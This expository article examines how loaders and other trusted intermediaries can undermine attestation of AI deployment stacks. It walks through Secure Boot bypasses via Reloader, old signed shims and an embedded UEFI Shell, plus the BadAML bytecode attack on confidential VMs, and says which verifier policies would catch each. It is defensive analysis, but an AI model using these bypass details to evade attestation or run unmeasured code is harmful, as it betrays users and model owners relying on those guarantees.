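# Whether trusted intermediaries can defeat signature-based attestation of AI deployment stacks

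## What attestation proves about a chain of software

In attestation, a machine gives a remote party a signed report of the hardware and software it is running. The verifier, which is either the remote party or a program acting for it, checks the report against a policy and then decides whether to trust the machine with data such as a medical record, the key to an encrypted file, or a question to an AI model. Without attestation, a cloud customer must rely on the operator's word about which programs handle their data.

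AI companies and their users have their own reasons to want attestation. A company may need to run its model on someone else's machines without letting the machines' owner copy it. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, the Internet Engineering Task Force's general description of attestation by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, includes a use case in which the model's owner releases the model, or the key that decrypts it, only to a device whose report passes. A user who sends a confidential prompt would like to know that the machine runs the program its operator advertises, and that no other program there can read the prompt.

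Computers start in stages, and each stage loads the next. A program that passes the verifier's check and then controls what runs after it is a trusted intermediary. If it loads unmeasured code, which leaves no trace in the evidence, the attestation report still looks normal. How much this undermines attestation depends on what each stage verifies and records about the next.

### Hashes, signatures and the root of trust

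A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a string of fixed length, commonly 256 or 384 bits. The same file always gives the same string, changing a single byte gives a different one, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two files with the same hash. When a machine loads code or data, it records a hash of it, called a measurement. A reference value is the measurement that the verifier expects.

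To make a digital signature, the holder of a private key signs a message, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that this holder signed exactly this message. A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular party, so a verifier that trusts one key can also trust keys certified with it.

None of this helps if the program that computes a hash can report a false one, so another component has to measure that program. The chain of measurements has to start with a component that nothing else on the machine measures, called the root of trust. The Trusted Computing Group's *PC Client Platform Firmware Profile Specification* (2023), the industry standard for measurement on PCs, describes the root of trust for measurement as "implicitly trusted". On a PC, this root includes the first firmware code to run. A second component, the Trusted Platform Module (TPM),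 stores measurements and signs reports; it is either a separate chip or a function of the processor. The machine's manufacturer vouches for these parts, because the machine produces no evidence about them.

The trusted computing base (TCB) is all the hardware and software that must behave correctly for a guarantee to hold. It always includes the root of trust. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu et al., 2026) points out that it also includes the verifier's own checking code, because a sound report is of little use to a client that compares it with the wrong value.

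### Secure Boot and measured boot

Secure Boot is a PC firmware feature that refuses to run boot programs without an accepted signature. The firmware holds one database of keys and hashes it accepts and another of those it forbids. According to *On Secure Boot, TPMs, SBAT, and downgrades*, by the security company Neodyme, nearly every PC comes with two Microsoft certificates in the first database. Microsoft uses one for Windows boot loaders and the other for everything else, including the small programs that start Linux.

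Measured boot records without necessarily blocking anything. Each stage hashes the next one before starting it and passes the hash to the TPM, which has a set of registers for the purpose, typically 24. No program can write a value of its choice into a register. It can only extend the register, by this rule:

new = H(old ‖ H(component))

Here H is the hash function and ‖ joins two strings end to end. Extending is the only way to change a register, according to TianoCore's *TCG Trusted Boot Chain in EDK II*, the documentation of an open-source PC firmware. A program can therefore add to the record but cannot remove an earlier entry, and the boot registers return to their starting value only when the machine restarts. The machine also keeps an ordinary log of the individual hashes. A verifier repeats the calculation from the log, and if the result equals the register value the TPM signed, no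 hash in the log is missing, altered or out of order.

The record covers the whole boot chain only if each stage records the components that follow it. The UAPI Group's *Linux TPM PCR Registry* lists which component uses which register on Linux. Firmware records the boot loader's hash in register 4. GRUB, a common boot loader, then records its commands in register 8 and every file it reads, including the kernel, in register 9. Other boot programs use other registers. The Trusted Computing Group's firmware profile places no requirements on boot loaders, but it warns that a loader that records nothing about later components breaks the chain. The evidence then covers the boot only up to the point where the machine handed control to that loader.

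### One loader, two payloads

Suppose the firmware measures a loader L into a register that begins at zero, then starts L. The register now holds r = H(0 ‖ H(L)). L can start either P1, an operating system that outside reviewers have read, or P2, a copy of P1 that also writes every prompt to the operator's disk. The final register value depends on what L does just before it hands over control.

| What L records | Final register with P1 | Final register with P2 |
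|---|---|---|
| The payload's hash | H(r ‖ H(P1)) | H(r ‖ H(P2)) |
| Nothing | r | r |
| The certificate K of the payload's signer | H(r ‖ H(K)) | H(r ‖ H(K)) |

When L records the payload's hash, the two values differ, and a verifier can accept one and reject the other. When L records nothing, the values are identical. A policy takes a report and returns a verdict, so if nothing in the report depends on the payload, the verdict doesn't either. No policy applied to the report, however strict, can then accept P1 and reject P2, even though L's measurement is correct and the signature on the report is genuine.

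P1 cannot repair the gap by recording itself, because P2 can extend the same register with the hash of P1. The Trusted Computing Group's profile warns of a similar attack, in which malicious code runs early and adds later entries to make it seem that it never ran. Birkholz and colleagues accordingly describe a cascade in which each layer measures the next before starting it. Researchers have also studied this principle formally.

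If a measurement records only the signer, any two payloads from the same signer produce the same measurement. Register 7 on a PC works this way. It holds the Secure Boot settings and the database entry that the firmware used to validate each boot program. The firmware records each entry only once, so a second program from the same signer adds nothing. The firmware also records the exact hash of each boot program it loads in register 4, and the policy determines which of the two registers counts.

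Even if L records nothing, the verifier can tell from L's own measurement what ran, provided that L contains the hash of P1 and refuses to start anything else. Linux systems can protect their file systems in this way, with the kernel checking each block it reads against a measured root hash. If L instead contains a public key and refuses anything not signed with that key, the verifier learns that some payload from that signer is running. In general, the verifier learns from a measurement of L that the payload is one L would start. If L would start anything, the measurement gives no information about the payload. An unmeasured configuration file can also widen the set of payloads L would start without changing L itself.

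### One attestation, step by step

Cloud services that promise to keep AI prompts private often rely on a confidential virtual machine (CVM), a virtual machine whose memory the processor protects from the host. The host is the physical machine and the software that runs virtual machines on it, all controlled by the operator. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) describes a design by the processor maker AMD that treats the host software as an adversary. The host can still pause the CVM or switch it off, but it cannot read the CVM's memory or change it undetected. The customer must still trust AMD, the software inside the CVM, and whoever houses the hardware. The hardware is usually housed by the same cloud company that operates the host, so the customer must trust that company not to open the machine, even though the design protects against its host software.

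An exchange between a user's client program, acting as verifier, and a CVM that serves a model runs as follows.

1. At launch, before the CVM runs, a separate security processor on the AMD chip measures its initial contents page by page. Each step hashes the previous result together with the hash of the page, its address, its type and its permissions. The outcome is the launch digest. A change in any measured page, or in the loading order, gives a different digest.
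2. The client sends a challenge, a fresh random number known as a nonce.
3. The CVM asks the security processor for a report and supplies 64 bytes of its own for inclusion. It uses them for a hash that covers the nonce and the public key of its encrypted connection.
4. The security processor signs a report of about one kilobyte, which contains the launch digest, those 64 bytes, the firmware versions and various settings. The signing key is specific to the chip and its firmware version.
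5. The client checks the signature and follows the certificates back to AMD's root key, of which it should already hold a copy.
6. It compares the contents with its policy. The launch digest must equal a reference value, debugging must be off, the firmware must be recent enough, and the 64 bytes must match the nonce and the connection key. Without this last comparison an operator could replay an old report, or present a report from one machine while the connection ends in another.
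7. If everything matches, the client releases the prompt. In the case of a model owner, it releases the decryption key for the weights.

The procedure is effective because release depends on the verifier's result. The Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026) observes that a verifier has no effect on security if it only writes results to a log that nobody reads. The check must also happen before the client sends any sensitive text. Xie and colleagues built an attested version of an API router, a go-between that forwards requests to several model providers and ordinarily sees them all in plain text. Their client withholds the body of a request until the router's measurement and connection key have passed verification. They write that earlier attested routers let the client check only after it had sent the request, when a dishonest router would already have the text.

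In a typical launch, the digest covers the CVM's firmware, the Linux kernel, the initial ramdisk (a small file system used during startup), the kernel's command line and the initial state of the processor. It does not cover anything the CVM loads afterwards, such as file systems on disk or code from the network, so the kernel is in the position of L.

### Three signatures, and what "signature-based" means

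Signatures appear at three places in this machinery, and a valid signature at one of them is easily taken for assurance about another.

Firmware accepts a boot loader because a publisher, such as Microsoft, has signed it. The signature proves who released the program, but not which release it is or whether the publisher still considers it safe.

A processor or TPM signs the report, which shows that genuine hardware produced it. But a CVM running a malicious image also produces a validly signed report. Asad and colleagues stress that the verifier still has to check that the report's contents are what it expects.

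The software's owner can also sign the list of reference values, so that a verifier can keep one public key instead of a list that changes with every update. The UAPI Group describes TPM policies that release a secret either for one literal register state or for any state signed with a given key. In *Enrolling PCR11 does not work as expected*, Poettering explains that Linux administrators need to enrol the key only once, because each new system image comes with signatures on the register values it will produce.

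A signature-based check accepts any version of a component that an approved key has signed. The term here does not refer to the signature on the attestation report itself, which every report carries. The alternative is to compare the component's hash with a reference value. Operators like signature-based checks because a publisher can ship an update without anything else having to change. With hashes, every update needs a new reference value, and each verifier must have it before the update arrives. To compute that value independently, a verifier also needs a build that is reproducible byte for byte, which a single stray timestamp can prevent.

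Microsoft moved from one to the other with BitLocker, the disk encryption in Windows. In BitLocker's automatic mode, the TPM releases the disk key only when certain registers hold the right values. This decision is local but follows the same logic as a remote one. According to Neodyme, the older configuration used registers 0, 2, 4 and 11, which tied the key to the exact hashes of the firmware, the code on add-in cards and the boot loader. After an unanticipated update to any of these, the user had to enter a recovery key. The later configuration uses registers 7 and 11 and so depends on the boot loader's signer. Microsoft's documentation explains that this lets the company service components without changing the resulting measurements.

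The drawback is that old boot loaders also pass. Someone with physical access to a laptop can put back an earlier Windows boot loader with a known flaw. Because it is signed under the same certificate, register 7 has the same value and the TPM releases the key. In 2024 Microsoft responded by adding register 4 back to the default, but withdrew the change about a month later because firmware incompatibilities were sending some devices into recovery mode.

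Revocation, the withdrawal of trust from something signed or approved earlier, ought to solve this, but the firmware's list of forbidden items can typically hold only 32 kilobytes. One incident in 2020 used 10 of those kilobytes to forbid three certificates and 150 hashes. One Microsoft certificate covered about fifteen years of flawed Windows boot loaders, and the specification has no way to forbid everything below a given version. Microsoft released an optional update that forbids the old certificate and trusts a new one, with boot loaders that store a minimum version number and refuse to run below it. Linux has the same problem, as shown by eleven old shims, which are signed boot programs.

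Signing the reference values falls between the two methods. The key's owner must approve each exact measurement, so an unapproved P2 fails even if the publisher's code-signing key covers it. However, a value the owner approved two years ago still has a valid signature and passes unless the policy also sets a minimum version or date. AMD offers a similar mechanism for CVMs, in which the owner signs the expected launch digest in advance. The security processor will not complete a launch that does not match, and the report then identifies the owner's key. Asad and colleagues note that a verifier can then track authorised signers instead of every legitimate measurement.

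Such a report still contains the exact launch digest beside the key. I think it is more useful to distinguish between lenient policies and thin evidence. Under a lenient policy, the verifier checks only the signer even though the evidence identifies the version, so the verifier can fix the problem by changing its policy. Thin evidence doesn't contain the version at all, so fixing it requires a change to the machine.

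### Identity and good behaviour

Even an exact match on every layer shows only which code the machine loaded. Asad and colleagues call the measurement "an identity, not a behavioural assertion", and a report on a backdoored image is as accurate as a report on a clean one. The measurement also covers only the launch. If an attacker exploits a kernel flaw an hour later, the launch digest and every later report that relies on it stay the same.

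A measurement identifies the code, but before anyone can trust that code, somebody has to examine it and tie the result to the measurement. The Trusted Computing Group's article considers a government that compels a cloud provider to deploy a compromised build. A customer who sees only an opaque hash has no protection against this, because the provider will present the new hash as the correct one. The compromised build is harder to hide if the provider publishes its programs together with a transparency log, a public record of released software that exposes secret releases. Publication does not guarantee that anyone reads the code, however.

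### Four questions for an AI deployment stack

For each hand-over from one component to the next, four questions locate a failure.

- Who chose the next code? Birkholz and colleagues note that a boot loader may have several kernels to choose from, and that only an intact one will choose properly. Being intact is not sufficient, since an unaltered loader will follow a configuration file that an attacker wrote.
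- Was it verified, that is, did anything check a hash or signature and refuse to continue on a mismatch?
- Was it recorded, and by its exact hash or only by its signer?
- Did the verifier hold a reference value for it, and compare the two?

In the BitLocker downgrade, the failure came at the last question on this list, because the policy did not cover register 4. The attacker chose the boot loader, but Secure Boot verified its signature and the firmware recorded its exact hash in that register. With the loader that records nothing, the failure comes one question earlier, and no change of policy can fix it.

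The deployment stack of an AI service is everything, from processor firmware to model weights, used to answer a request. It contains many hand-overs of this kind. The table shows a simplified stack for a model running in an AMD CVM with a GPU attached.

| Layer | What chooses it | What the CVM's report shows |
|---|---|---|
| Processor microcode and security firmware | The operator, among versions that the vendor's rollback limits allow | Version numbers |
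| Host operating system and virtual machine manager | The operator | Almost nothing, since the design treats them as hostile |
| CVM firmware, kernel, initial ramdisk, command line | The host supplies them at launch | Exact contents, through the launch digest |
| File systems, libraries, the server program that runs the model | The kernel and start-up scripts | Nothing, unless a measured component checks or records them |
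| Configuration files | Whichever program reads them | The same |
| GPU firmware | The operator and the GPU's vendor | Nothing; the GPU has to supply its own evidence |
| Model weights and the files that come with them | The server program | Nothing, unless a measured component checks or records them |

Most AI-specific layers are in the lower half, which the launch digest does not cover. Weights are the largest files on the machine and typically load last, so attestation covers them only if a measured program hashes them or rejects the wrong ones. GPUs pose a separate difficulty because the CVM has to send them its data for computation. According to the Trusted Computing Group's article, newer accelerators support encrypted links that end inside the CVM, so the data is not exposed to the host. On ordinary PCs, the group's firmware profile recommends recording the firmware of attached devices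 but does not yet require it. If a device's firmware changes while the operating system is running, the old measurement remains until the next boot.

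## Signed boot loaders that run unsigned code

Commercial software has included a loader that passes the signature check and then starts any program without recording it. In January 2025 the security company ESET described one called Reloader, which Microsoft had signed and seven vendors shipped with their PC recovery products. In 2026 ESET reported eleven old shims, the small Microsoft-signed programs that start Linux. With either Reloader or the shims, unsigned code could run while Secure Boot was on, though the shims took more steps. Whether a remote verifier would also have accepted the machine depends on what the firmware recorded and what the verifier compared.

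### Reloader and its private program loader

Modern PC firmware follows the UEFI standard, which gives boot programs a service, LoadImage, for loading other programs. When Secure Boot is on, LoadImage rejects any program that matches no entry in db, the firmware's database of accepted items, or that matches an entry in dbx, its database of forbidden items. A boot program that always uses this service cannot start unsigned code, even by mistake.

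Reloader's developers had written their own loader, which read a data file from the disk partition that holds the boot programs, removed a trivial layer of encryption, copied the program inside into memory and started it without checking a signature. The program that came with the product was unsigned but harmless. Anyone able to write to that partition could replace it with another program, which would run before the operating system, with the firmware's privileges. ESET built a working demonstration but saw no real attacks in the data its security products collect. The flaw's public identifier is CVE-2024-7344.

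The firmware's check worked as designed. Microsoft's signature on Reloader was genuine, and the firmware cannot learn from a signature how a program will load the next one. The mistake happened earlier, in the review before signing. ESET writes that Microsoft's published requirements don't make clear what this review includes. The review had missed a similar fault before. In 2022 the firmware security company Eclypsium found three vulnerable boot loaders with Microsoft signatures, according to CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of vulnerabilities. One of the three had an unsafe loader much like Reloader's.

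The flaw also affects computers that never had the recovery software. Firmware accepts any program that matches db, whether or not it belongs on that machine, so an attacker can bring a copy of Reloader. For the same reason, the vendors' patches did little to protect people who didn't use their software.

ESET's summary says it reported the flaw in June 2024, but its detailed timeline puts the discovery on 8 July and the report to CERT/CC on 9 July. The vendors' first patch, on 20 August, fixed the reported flaw but introduced another with the same cause, and a second patch followed on 28 August. The old Reloader still carried a valid signature, so firmware kept accepting it until Microsoft added its hashes to the dbx revocation list on 14 January 2025, four and a half months after the second patch. CERT/CC's *Howyar Reloader UEFI bootloader vulnerable to unsigned software execution* (2025)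 explains that the updated list must also reach the memory chip on each machine's motherboard, and Red Hat's *CVE-2024-7344* warns that Linux systems stay exposed until it does. ESET considered the delay quite good compared with similar cases.

### From firmware to kernel through a shim

Linux distributions release new boot loaders and kernels often, and each build has a different hash. Sending every one to Microsoft for a signature would be slow. ESET's *Forgotten UEFI shims undermining Secure Boot* (2026) describes the arrangement that distributions use in its place:

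1. The firmware checks the shim against Microsoft's third-party certificate in db, then starts it.
2. The shim checks the next boot loader, usually GRUB 2, against a certificate that the distribution built into the shim before Microsoft signed it.
3. GRUB 2 has the kernel checked against the same certificate and starts it.

Microsoft signs only the shim, which changes rarely, and the Linux distribution signs everything loaded after it. A shim needs its own loading code because the firmware's LoadImage function would reject a GRUB signed only by Debian or Red Hat. This code replaces the firmware's signature check with its own, so a private loader is not a fault in itself. Reloader was at fault because its loader omitted the check.

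This arrangement also means that one Microsoft signature allows many programs to run. Each of the eleven shims accepts anywhere from fewer than ten programs, for specialised tools, to nearly a hundred, for well-known distributions. The programs' timestamps run from 2013 to 2025, so many of them contain flaws that have been public for years. ESET's example is an Oracle Linux shim that accepts a copy of GRUB 2 from an old installation disc. That copy includes a module designed to start kernels without any signature check, so using it takes no sophisticated exploit.

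CERT/CC's *Microsoft-signed UEFI shim bootloaders vulnerable to Secure Boot bypass* (2026) lists where the eleven shims came from. Six come from Linux distributions: Red Hat Enterprise Linux, CentOS, Oracle Linux, ROSA and two openSUSE builds. The other five come from a disk-wiping program, a PC diagnostics suite, a tool for managing office computers, a product for making bootable Windows drives, and the exam system of Finland's Matriculation Examination Board. As with Reloader, an attacker can copy any of them onto any machine that accepts the third-party certificate. American Megatrends, which writes firmware for many PC makers, told CERT/CC that its products contain none of these shims, but that machines using its firmware would load them.

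ESET reported the shims on 16 February 2026, and Microsoft revoked them on 9 June.

### Denylists that old shims do not read

Firmware can forbid a boot program, and newer shims enforce two further lists of forbidden programs. An attacker who substitutes an old shim removes the code that enforces those two lists.

The first concerns Machine Owner Keys (MOKs), which let a computer's owner approve their own certificates, for example to sign in-house tools. The shim keeps one list of approved keys and another of revoked ones. It has read the approved list since version 0.3 but has enforced the revoked list only since version 0.9. Suppose a company revokes a signing key after finding flaws in its tools, but leaves the key in the approved list because the revocation takes priority. ESET points out that an attacker can then install the Finnish exam board's shim, version 0.8, which ignores the revocation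 and starts the flawed tools.

The other list is part of Secure Boot Advanced Targeting (SBAT), which revokes whole versions of a program, while dbx revokes single files. Each program carries a generation number covered by its signature, and its developers raise the number with each security fix. The machine stores the lowest acceptable number for each component. At every boot, the shim checks its own number against that minimum, then does the same for each program it loads, so one short entry can block every flawed version of GRUB. The shim, not the firmware, makes these checks, and only from version 15.3 on. An earlier shim doesn't check the minimum and will start a GRUB that SBAT has revoked, as long as its signature is valid.

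| Mechanism | What it forbids | What enforces it | Effect on the eleven shims |
|---|---|---|---|
| dbx | Individual hashes, occasionally certificates | The firmware | Blocks them once their hashes are on the list |
| MOK denylist | Keys and hashes that the machine's owner has revoked | Shim 0.9 and later | The four shims below version 0.9 ignore it |
| SBAT | All versions below a minimum | Shim 15.3 and later | All eleven ignore it |
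| Microsoft's Security Version Number | All versions below a minimum | Windows Boot Manager, since April 2024 | None |

Old shims also check dbx before starting the next program, and this check had its own flaw, CVE-2026-10797. A signed program file records the length of its signature in both the file's main header and a small header on the signature itself. In the affected shims, the code that verifies signatures took the length from the main header, while the code that looks for revoked certificates took it from the signature's header. An attacker can change the signature's header without invalidating the signature, because a signature cannot cover itself. Verification then succeeds, but the revocation check compares the denylists with meaningless data and finds no match. The flaw defeats only the revocation of certificates. It does not affect revoked hashes or programs signed with keys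 from outside the shim.

The shim project had fixed this flaw about ten years earlier and described it in the note accompanying the change, but it had no CVE number until ESET's report. The numbering is still inconsistent. ESET says the flaw affects shim versions 0.9 and below, while CERT/CC applies CVE-2026-10797 only to the Red Hat and CentOS shims, lists eight others under CVE-2026-8863, and gives the last no number. An administrator can check whether a machine is protected by looking for the eleven hashes in dbx rather than relying on the CVE numbers.

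The certificate behind all these signatures, Microsoft Corporation UEFI CA 2011, expired on 27 June 2026. Firmware ignores the expiry date when it verifies a boot program, so everything the certificate had made trusted stayed trusted. The firmware checks whether the certificate is in db and whether the certificate or the file's hash is in dbx. While the certificate stays in db, everything Microsoft signed with it will start, except for files that dbx blocks individually. Microsoft knew this and kept using the certificate for new submissions until the day it expired. Removing it from db would disable all the old shims at once, along with every current shim that has no newer signature.

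### What registers 4 and 7 record

None of this establishes what a remote verifier would have seen. The evidence for this stage of the boot is mainly in two of the TPM's add-only registers, PCR 4 and PCR 7.

Register 4 covers boot code. The Trusted Computing Group's firmware profile makes measurement part of LoadImage. The firmware copies a program into memory, records its hash, and only then prepares it to run. A program loaded another way is not measured at this step. The profile warns that a boot program that does not support measurement "may have loaded additional unmeasured code", but notes that register 4 still shows the entry to untrusted code.

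The firmware loaded Reloader through its own service, so Reloader's hash is in register 4. The firmware did not load the program that Reloader started, so that program's hash is missing unless Reloader recorded it. The profile does not require Reloader to do this, and ESET's analysis does not mention it. A verifier would therefore learn that Reloader ran but nothing about the program it started.

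Current shims, unlike Reloader, record what they load. Debian's *README.tpm* states that the shim adds each program's hash to register 4 before checking its signature. TianoCore's *Other Trusted Boot chains* adds that the shim records the owner's key lists in register 14. Volunteers added this behaviour. Matthew Garrett, a Linux security developer who blogs as mjg59, wrote patches that made the shim and GRUB measure what they load, because anyone who wanted attestation needed a boot loader that did so. Biesheuvel (2020) asked on a mailing list whether Microsoft required shims to use particular registers, and was told that it did not and that extending register 7 "just seemed like the right solution". A shim that predates such patches leaves the same gap as Reloader. GRUB can still leave a smaller gap today. The GNU manual states that GRUB measures nothing until its TPM module is loaded, and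 therefore recommends building the module into GRUB's core.

The settings recorded in register 7 include whether Secure Boot is on, the full contents of db and dbx, and the keys allowed to change those databases. The firmware must record these settings before it runs any code from outside the machine's manufacturer, so neither Reloader nor a shim can influence these entries. Only the entries for the signers of boot programs come later.

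The dbx entry in the log that accompanies the registers contains the database itself, and the recorded hash is computed from it. A verifier can therefore use a genuine report to see which programs the machine would have refused. If the eleven shims are missing from the list, the machine was vulnerable to them at that boot, whether or not anyone used one.

### Which verifiers would have noticed

Reloader and the shims bypass Secure Boot on any machine with an outdated dbx, meaning that they run code the firmware's policy should have blocked. Neither ESET nor CERT/CC reports that they also bypass attestation, which would mean that a verifier accepted a machine it should have rejected. ESET even recommends remote attestation as a way to detect signed loaders with undiscovered flaws, though this recommendation is sound only for some verifier policies.

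| What the verifier requires | Reloader on a machine that normally starts Windows | Reloader or an old shim on a machine that normally starts Linux |
|---|---|---|
| Secure Boot is on | Accepts | Accepts |
| Register 7 equals a reference value | Rejects | Can accept |
| The logged dbx forbids the known bad loaders | Rejects | Rejects |
| The usual boot loader's hash appears in the log for register 4 | Can accept | Can accept |
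| Every boot program's hash in register 4 is on an approved list | Rejects, unless the loader is on the list | Rejects, unless the loader is on the list |

These verdicts are inferred from the recording rules, not from published tests, and assume that the firmware follows those rules. Windows and Linux differ because Microsoft uses separate certificates for Windows and third-party boot loaders. On a Windows machine, starting Reloader adds the third-party certificate to register 7, where it does not normally appear, so the register ends with a different value. On a Linux machine, the third-party certificate is recorded anyway because it validates the usual shim. Reloader leaves out the entries that the shim would have added, but the code it starts can add them, so the final value can match the reference value exactly. This does not work if the machine's usual shim is signed under Microsoft's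 2023 certificate, because starting Reloader makes the firmware record the db entry for the 2011 certificate instead.

Comparing register 7 with a fixed value also causes errors after a dbx update, because every update changes the register. A verifier that still uses a reference value from May 2026 will reject a machine that has installed the June revocations and accept one that hasn't.

A verifier cannot rely on finding the expected loader in register 4, because malicious code can run first, make its run look like a failed boot attempt, and then start the real loader. Under the firmware profile, verifiers should therefore not disregard programs from failed attempts. A verifier that checks every boot program in the log against an approved list already includes them, and a single unfamiliar hash is enough for it to reject.

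Approved lists need upkeep, which is why Microsoft moved BitLocker away from register 4. A verifier that reads the log needs less upkeep. Shims change rarely, so an operator might have only a handful of approved hashes for them, and can handle the more frequent GRUB updates as separate entries. The Trusted Computing Group's *TCG PC Client Reference Integrity Manifest Specification Version 1.1 Revision 11* (2024) defines a file format in which manufacturers can publish reference values for such comparisons.

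No policy helps if the dangerous loader is on the approved list. A school that uses one of the recovery products would have approved Reloader's hash, because its machines start with it every day, and a company with old Red Hat servers would have approved their original shim. The evidence is then identical whether the loader started the usual program or a malicious one, so attestation fails in the full sense. The verifier can fix this by taking the hash off the list, without waiting for Microsoft or for an update to reach each motherboard.

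### The unknown number of trusted loaders

Schneier (2026), in *Long-Lived Vulnerability in Microsoft Secure Boot*, relays the charge that Microsoft, which oversees the signing of shims, failed to revoke publicly available shims after their vulnerabilities became known. ESET says little about blame and focuses on record-keeping. Since 2017, a public repository has documented each shim that volunteers review before Microsoft signs it. No comparable record exists for shims signed earlier, and ESET writes that "no one can reliably say how many" of them firmware still accepts.

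Microsoft has also signed third-party programs that are not shims, such as Reloader, and ESET knows of no public list of them. Researchers keep finding new cases. CERT/CC's *A Vulnerability in UEFI Applications allows for secure boot bypass* (2025) describes two Microsoft-signed programs from DTResearch that let a crafted firmware setting overwrite the structure that performs Secure Boot checks. Binarly (2025), a firmware security company, found 30 trusted command shells on hundreds of device models from seven manufacturers. Most of those shells are signed by a manufacturer instead of Microsoft, so they endanger only machines that hold that manufacturer's certificate.

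Revocation does work once someone has identified a bad program. Each hash takes 48 bytes in dbx, so all eleven shims need about half a kilobyte of the 32 kilobytes typically available, and lack of space can't explain why they remained trusted for a decade. Version-based revocation should also prevent a repeat, because raising the minimum accepted version number can make any shim from 15.3 on reject itself. ESET thinks the trend is positive and that each disclosure reduces the number of forgotten shims.

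This defence is convincing for new software but does little about old software, because SBAT works only on programs that contain the code for it. The forgotten programs don't, so someone has to find each one and be willing to report it. Installing revocations also carries risk. CERT/CC advises administrators to test each update and to install new trusted certificates before the revocations, since a machine that receives them in the wrong order may reject its own boot loader.

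The number of undiscovered signed boot loaders that run unsigned code matters a great deal for Secure Boot and for any verifier that relies on signers. It hardly matters for a verifier that checks register 4 against an approved list, because that verifier rejects any shim that is not on the list, including forgotten ones.

### A shell inside the firmware

Many manufacturers store the UEFI Shell, a diagnostic command line that needs no signature, on the same chip as the firmware. The shell can read and change physical memory, so the firmware normally hides its boot entry when Secure Boot is on. CERT/CC's *UEFI Shell module embedded in SPI Flash* (VU#718077, 8 September 2026) reports that Stas Lyakhov of Eclypsium found a way for an attacker who can create additional boot entries to open the shell anyway. The attacker can then use the shell to overwrite the values in memory on which Secure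 Boot depends and run unauthorised code.

The motherboard maker GIGABYTE traced the fault to the step that removes the shell's entry and confirmed that the corrected firmware removes all matching entries. American Megatrends is also affected, and a variant of the fault affects Cisco's UCS servers. Insyde, another firmware supplier, believes that most of its customers are safe because they do not allow the shell to run unsigned.

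This case is slightly harder for a verifier than Reloader. The shell is part of the approved firmware, so register 0, which records the firmware, has the same value whether or not anyone has used the shell. Under the firmware profile, starting the shell should still leave its hash and the chosen boot entry in register 4, where a verifier could catch it by checking against an approved list. CERT/CC's note does not discuss attestation, and nobody appears to have published a test. The remedy is a firmware update from the manufacturer, which changes register 0, so a verifier can require the corrected version.

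### How far AI servers are exposed

All these attacks require administrator rights or physical access to change what the machine boots. Reloader and the shims also require a machine whose db contains Microsoft's third-party certificate and whose dbx lacks the relevant hash. Some Windows 11 business PCs leave the certificate out by default, but a Linux server that boots through a Microsoft-signed shim needs it, and AI models commonly run on Linux servers. An operator with enough expertise can replace Microsoft's certificates with its own and sign its own boot programs. ESET, citing guidance from the US National Security Agency, calls this effective but difficult to manage at scale.

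CERT/CC asked cloud operators to prioritize the revocations. Its note on the shims, last revised on 14 July 2026, lists the status of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and the server maker Supermicro as unknown, which means only that they had sent no statement. Large operators may well have updated their machines or never have trusted the certificate.

Security advisories usually treat these flaws as less serious because exploiting them requires administrator rights. That requirement helps protect a company against outsiders, who must first break into the server by other means, but it does not protect a user who relies on attestation to avoid trusting the operator. The operator already has administrator rights, physical access and control over when dbx is updated. The requirement also offers less protection when a provider rents out whole machines, because each customer has administrator rights for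 a time and could leave malicious code behind for the next.

The damage a bad loader can do depends on where the model runs. If it runs directly on the host, code that starts before the kernel can change the kernel and read every prompt, and the host's registers are the user's only evidence about the boot. If the model runs in a confidential virtual machine (CVM), the design assumes the host is hostile, so a compromised host boot loader does not by itself expose the CVM's memory. But a CVM that boots from a virtual disk can contain the same chain of firmware, shim, GRUB and kernel, with its own db and dbx, so CERT/CC's advice covers the startup of virtual machines as well as physical ones. If such a CVM's launch digest covers only the virtual firmware, the verifier also has to check the boot programs recorded in the CVM's virtual TPM.

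## Hardware tables that a confidential virtual machine executes

A CVM can run unmeasured code even when every program inside it is current and works as designed. An operating system needs a description of its hardware, and in a virtual machine the host supplies it. Part of that description is executable code, which the guest (the virtual machine) runs in its own kernel. In *BadAML*, Takekoshi, Mori and colleagues (2025) showed how a malicious host can use this code to take over a CVM without changing the launch digest, an attack they first presented at Black Hat Europe in 2024.

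### Bytecode in a hardware description

The Advanced Configuration and Power Interface (ACPI) is the standard that firmware uses to describe a computer's hardware to the operating system in a set of tables. Most tables contain plain data in a fixed format, such as a list of processors. A few also contain small programs in a bytecode called ACPI Machine Language (AML), which the kernel interprets to operate particular devices. The kernel runs some of this bytecode automatically, for example when it initialises a device. AML is a full programming language, and an AML program can read or write any physical memory address.

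Meyer (2026), in *Reproducing and mitigating BadAML*, traces the tables' route in a common setup:

1. QEMU, the host program that runs the virtual machine, generates tables to match the machine's memory, processors and devices.
2. QEMU passes them to the guest's firmware through a virtual device called fw_cfg.
3. The firmware makes them available to the guest's kernel.
4. The kernel interprets the bytecode with its own privileges.

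This channel is older than CVMs, and Microsoft Azure has equivalents. It posed no special danger in an ordinary virtual machine, because the host could already read and change all of the guest's memory. A CVM blocks this access to private pages, which the processor encrypts, but not to shared pages, which the guest uses to exchange data with devices. However, the AML interpreter runs inside the guest, so the host's bytecode can reach private pages that the host itself cannot.

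The kernel is therefore a trusted intermediary, like the loader L that starts any payload, and its measurement gives the verifier no information about the bytecode. Checking the kernel's exact hash instead of its signer doesn't help, since the hash matches the expected value.

The bytecode can also change code that the processor has already measured. In the Linux demonstration, it gave the attacker full control of the guest by altering a start-up script in the initial ramdisk. The launch digest still reflected the original script.

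### What the tests established

Takekoshi and colleagues note that earlier attacks on CVMs depended on a specific processor or operating system, while BadAML depends only on ACPI. They demonstrated the attack on Linux and Windows. They then designed a defence and tested it on 18 configurations of CVMs rented from Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle, covering both operating systems and the two main CVM technologies, AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX. The defence stopped the attack without breaking legitimate bytecode.

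The researchers did not control the cloud providers' hosts, so they could not deliver a table the way a malicious provider would. According to Meyer, they instead loaded it from inside the guest, through a Linux feature that takes replacement ACPI tables from the initial ramdisk. Their tests show what the interpreter permits once it has a malicious table, but not that each of the four providers could deliver one unnoticed, because adding a table to the ramdisk changes any measurement that covers the ramdisk. The Linux demonstration also relied on an uncompressed ramdisk and on memory addresses specific to one setup.

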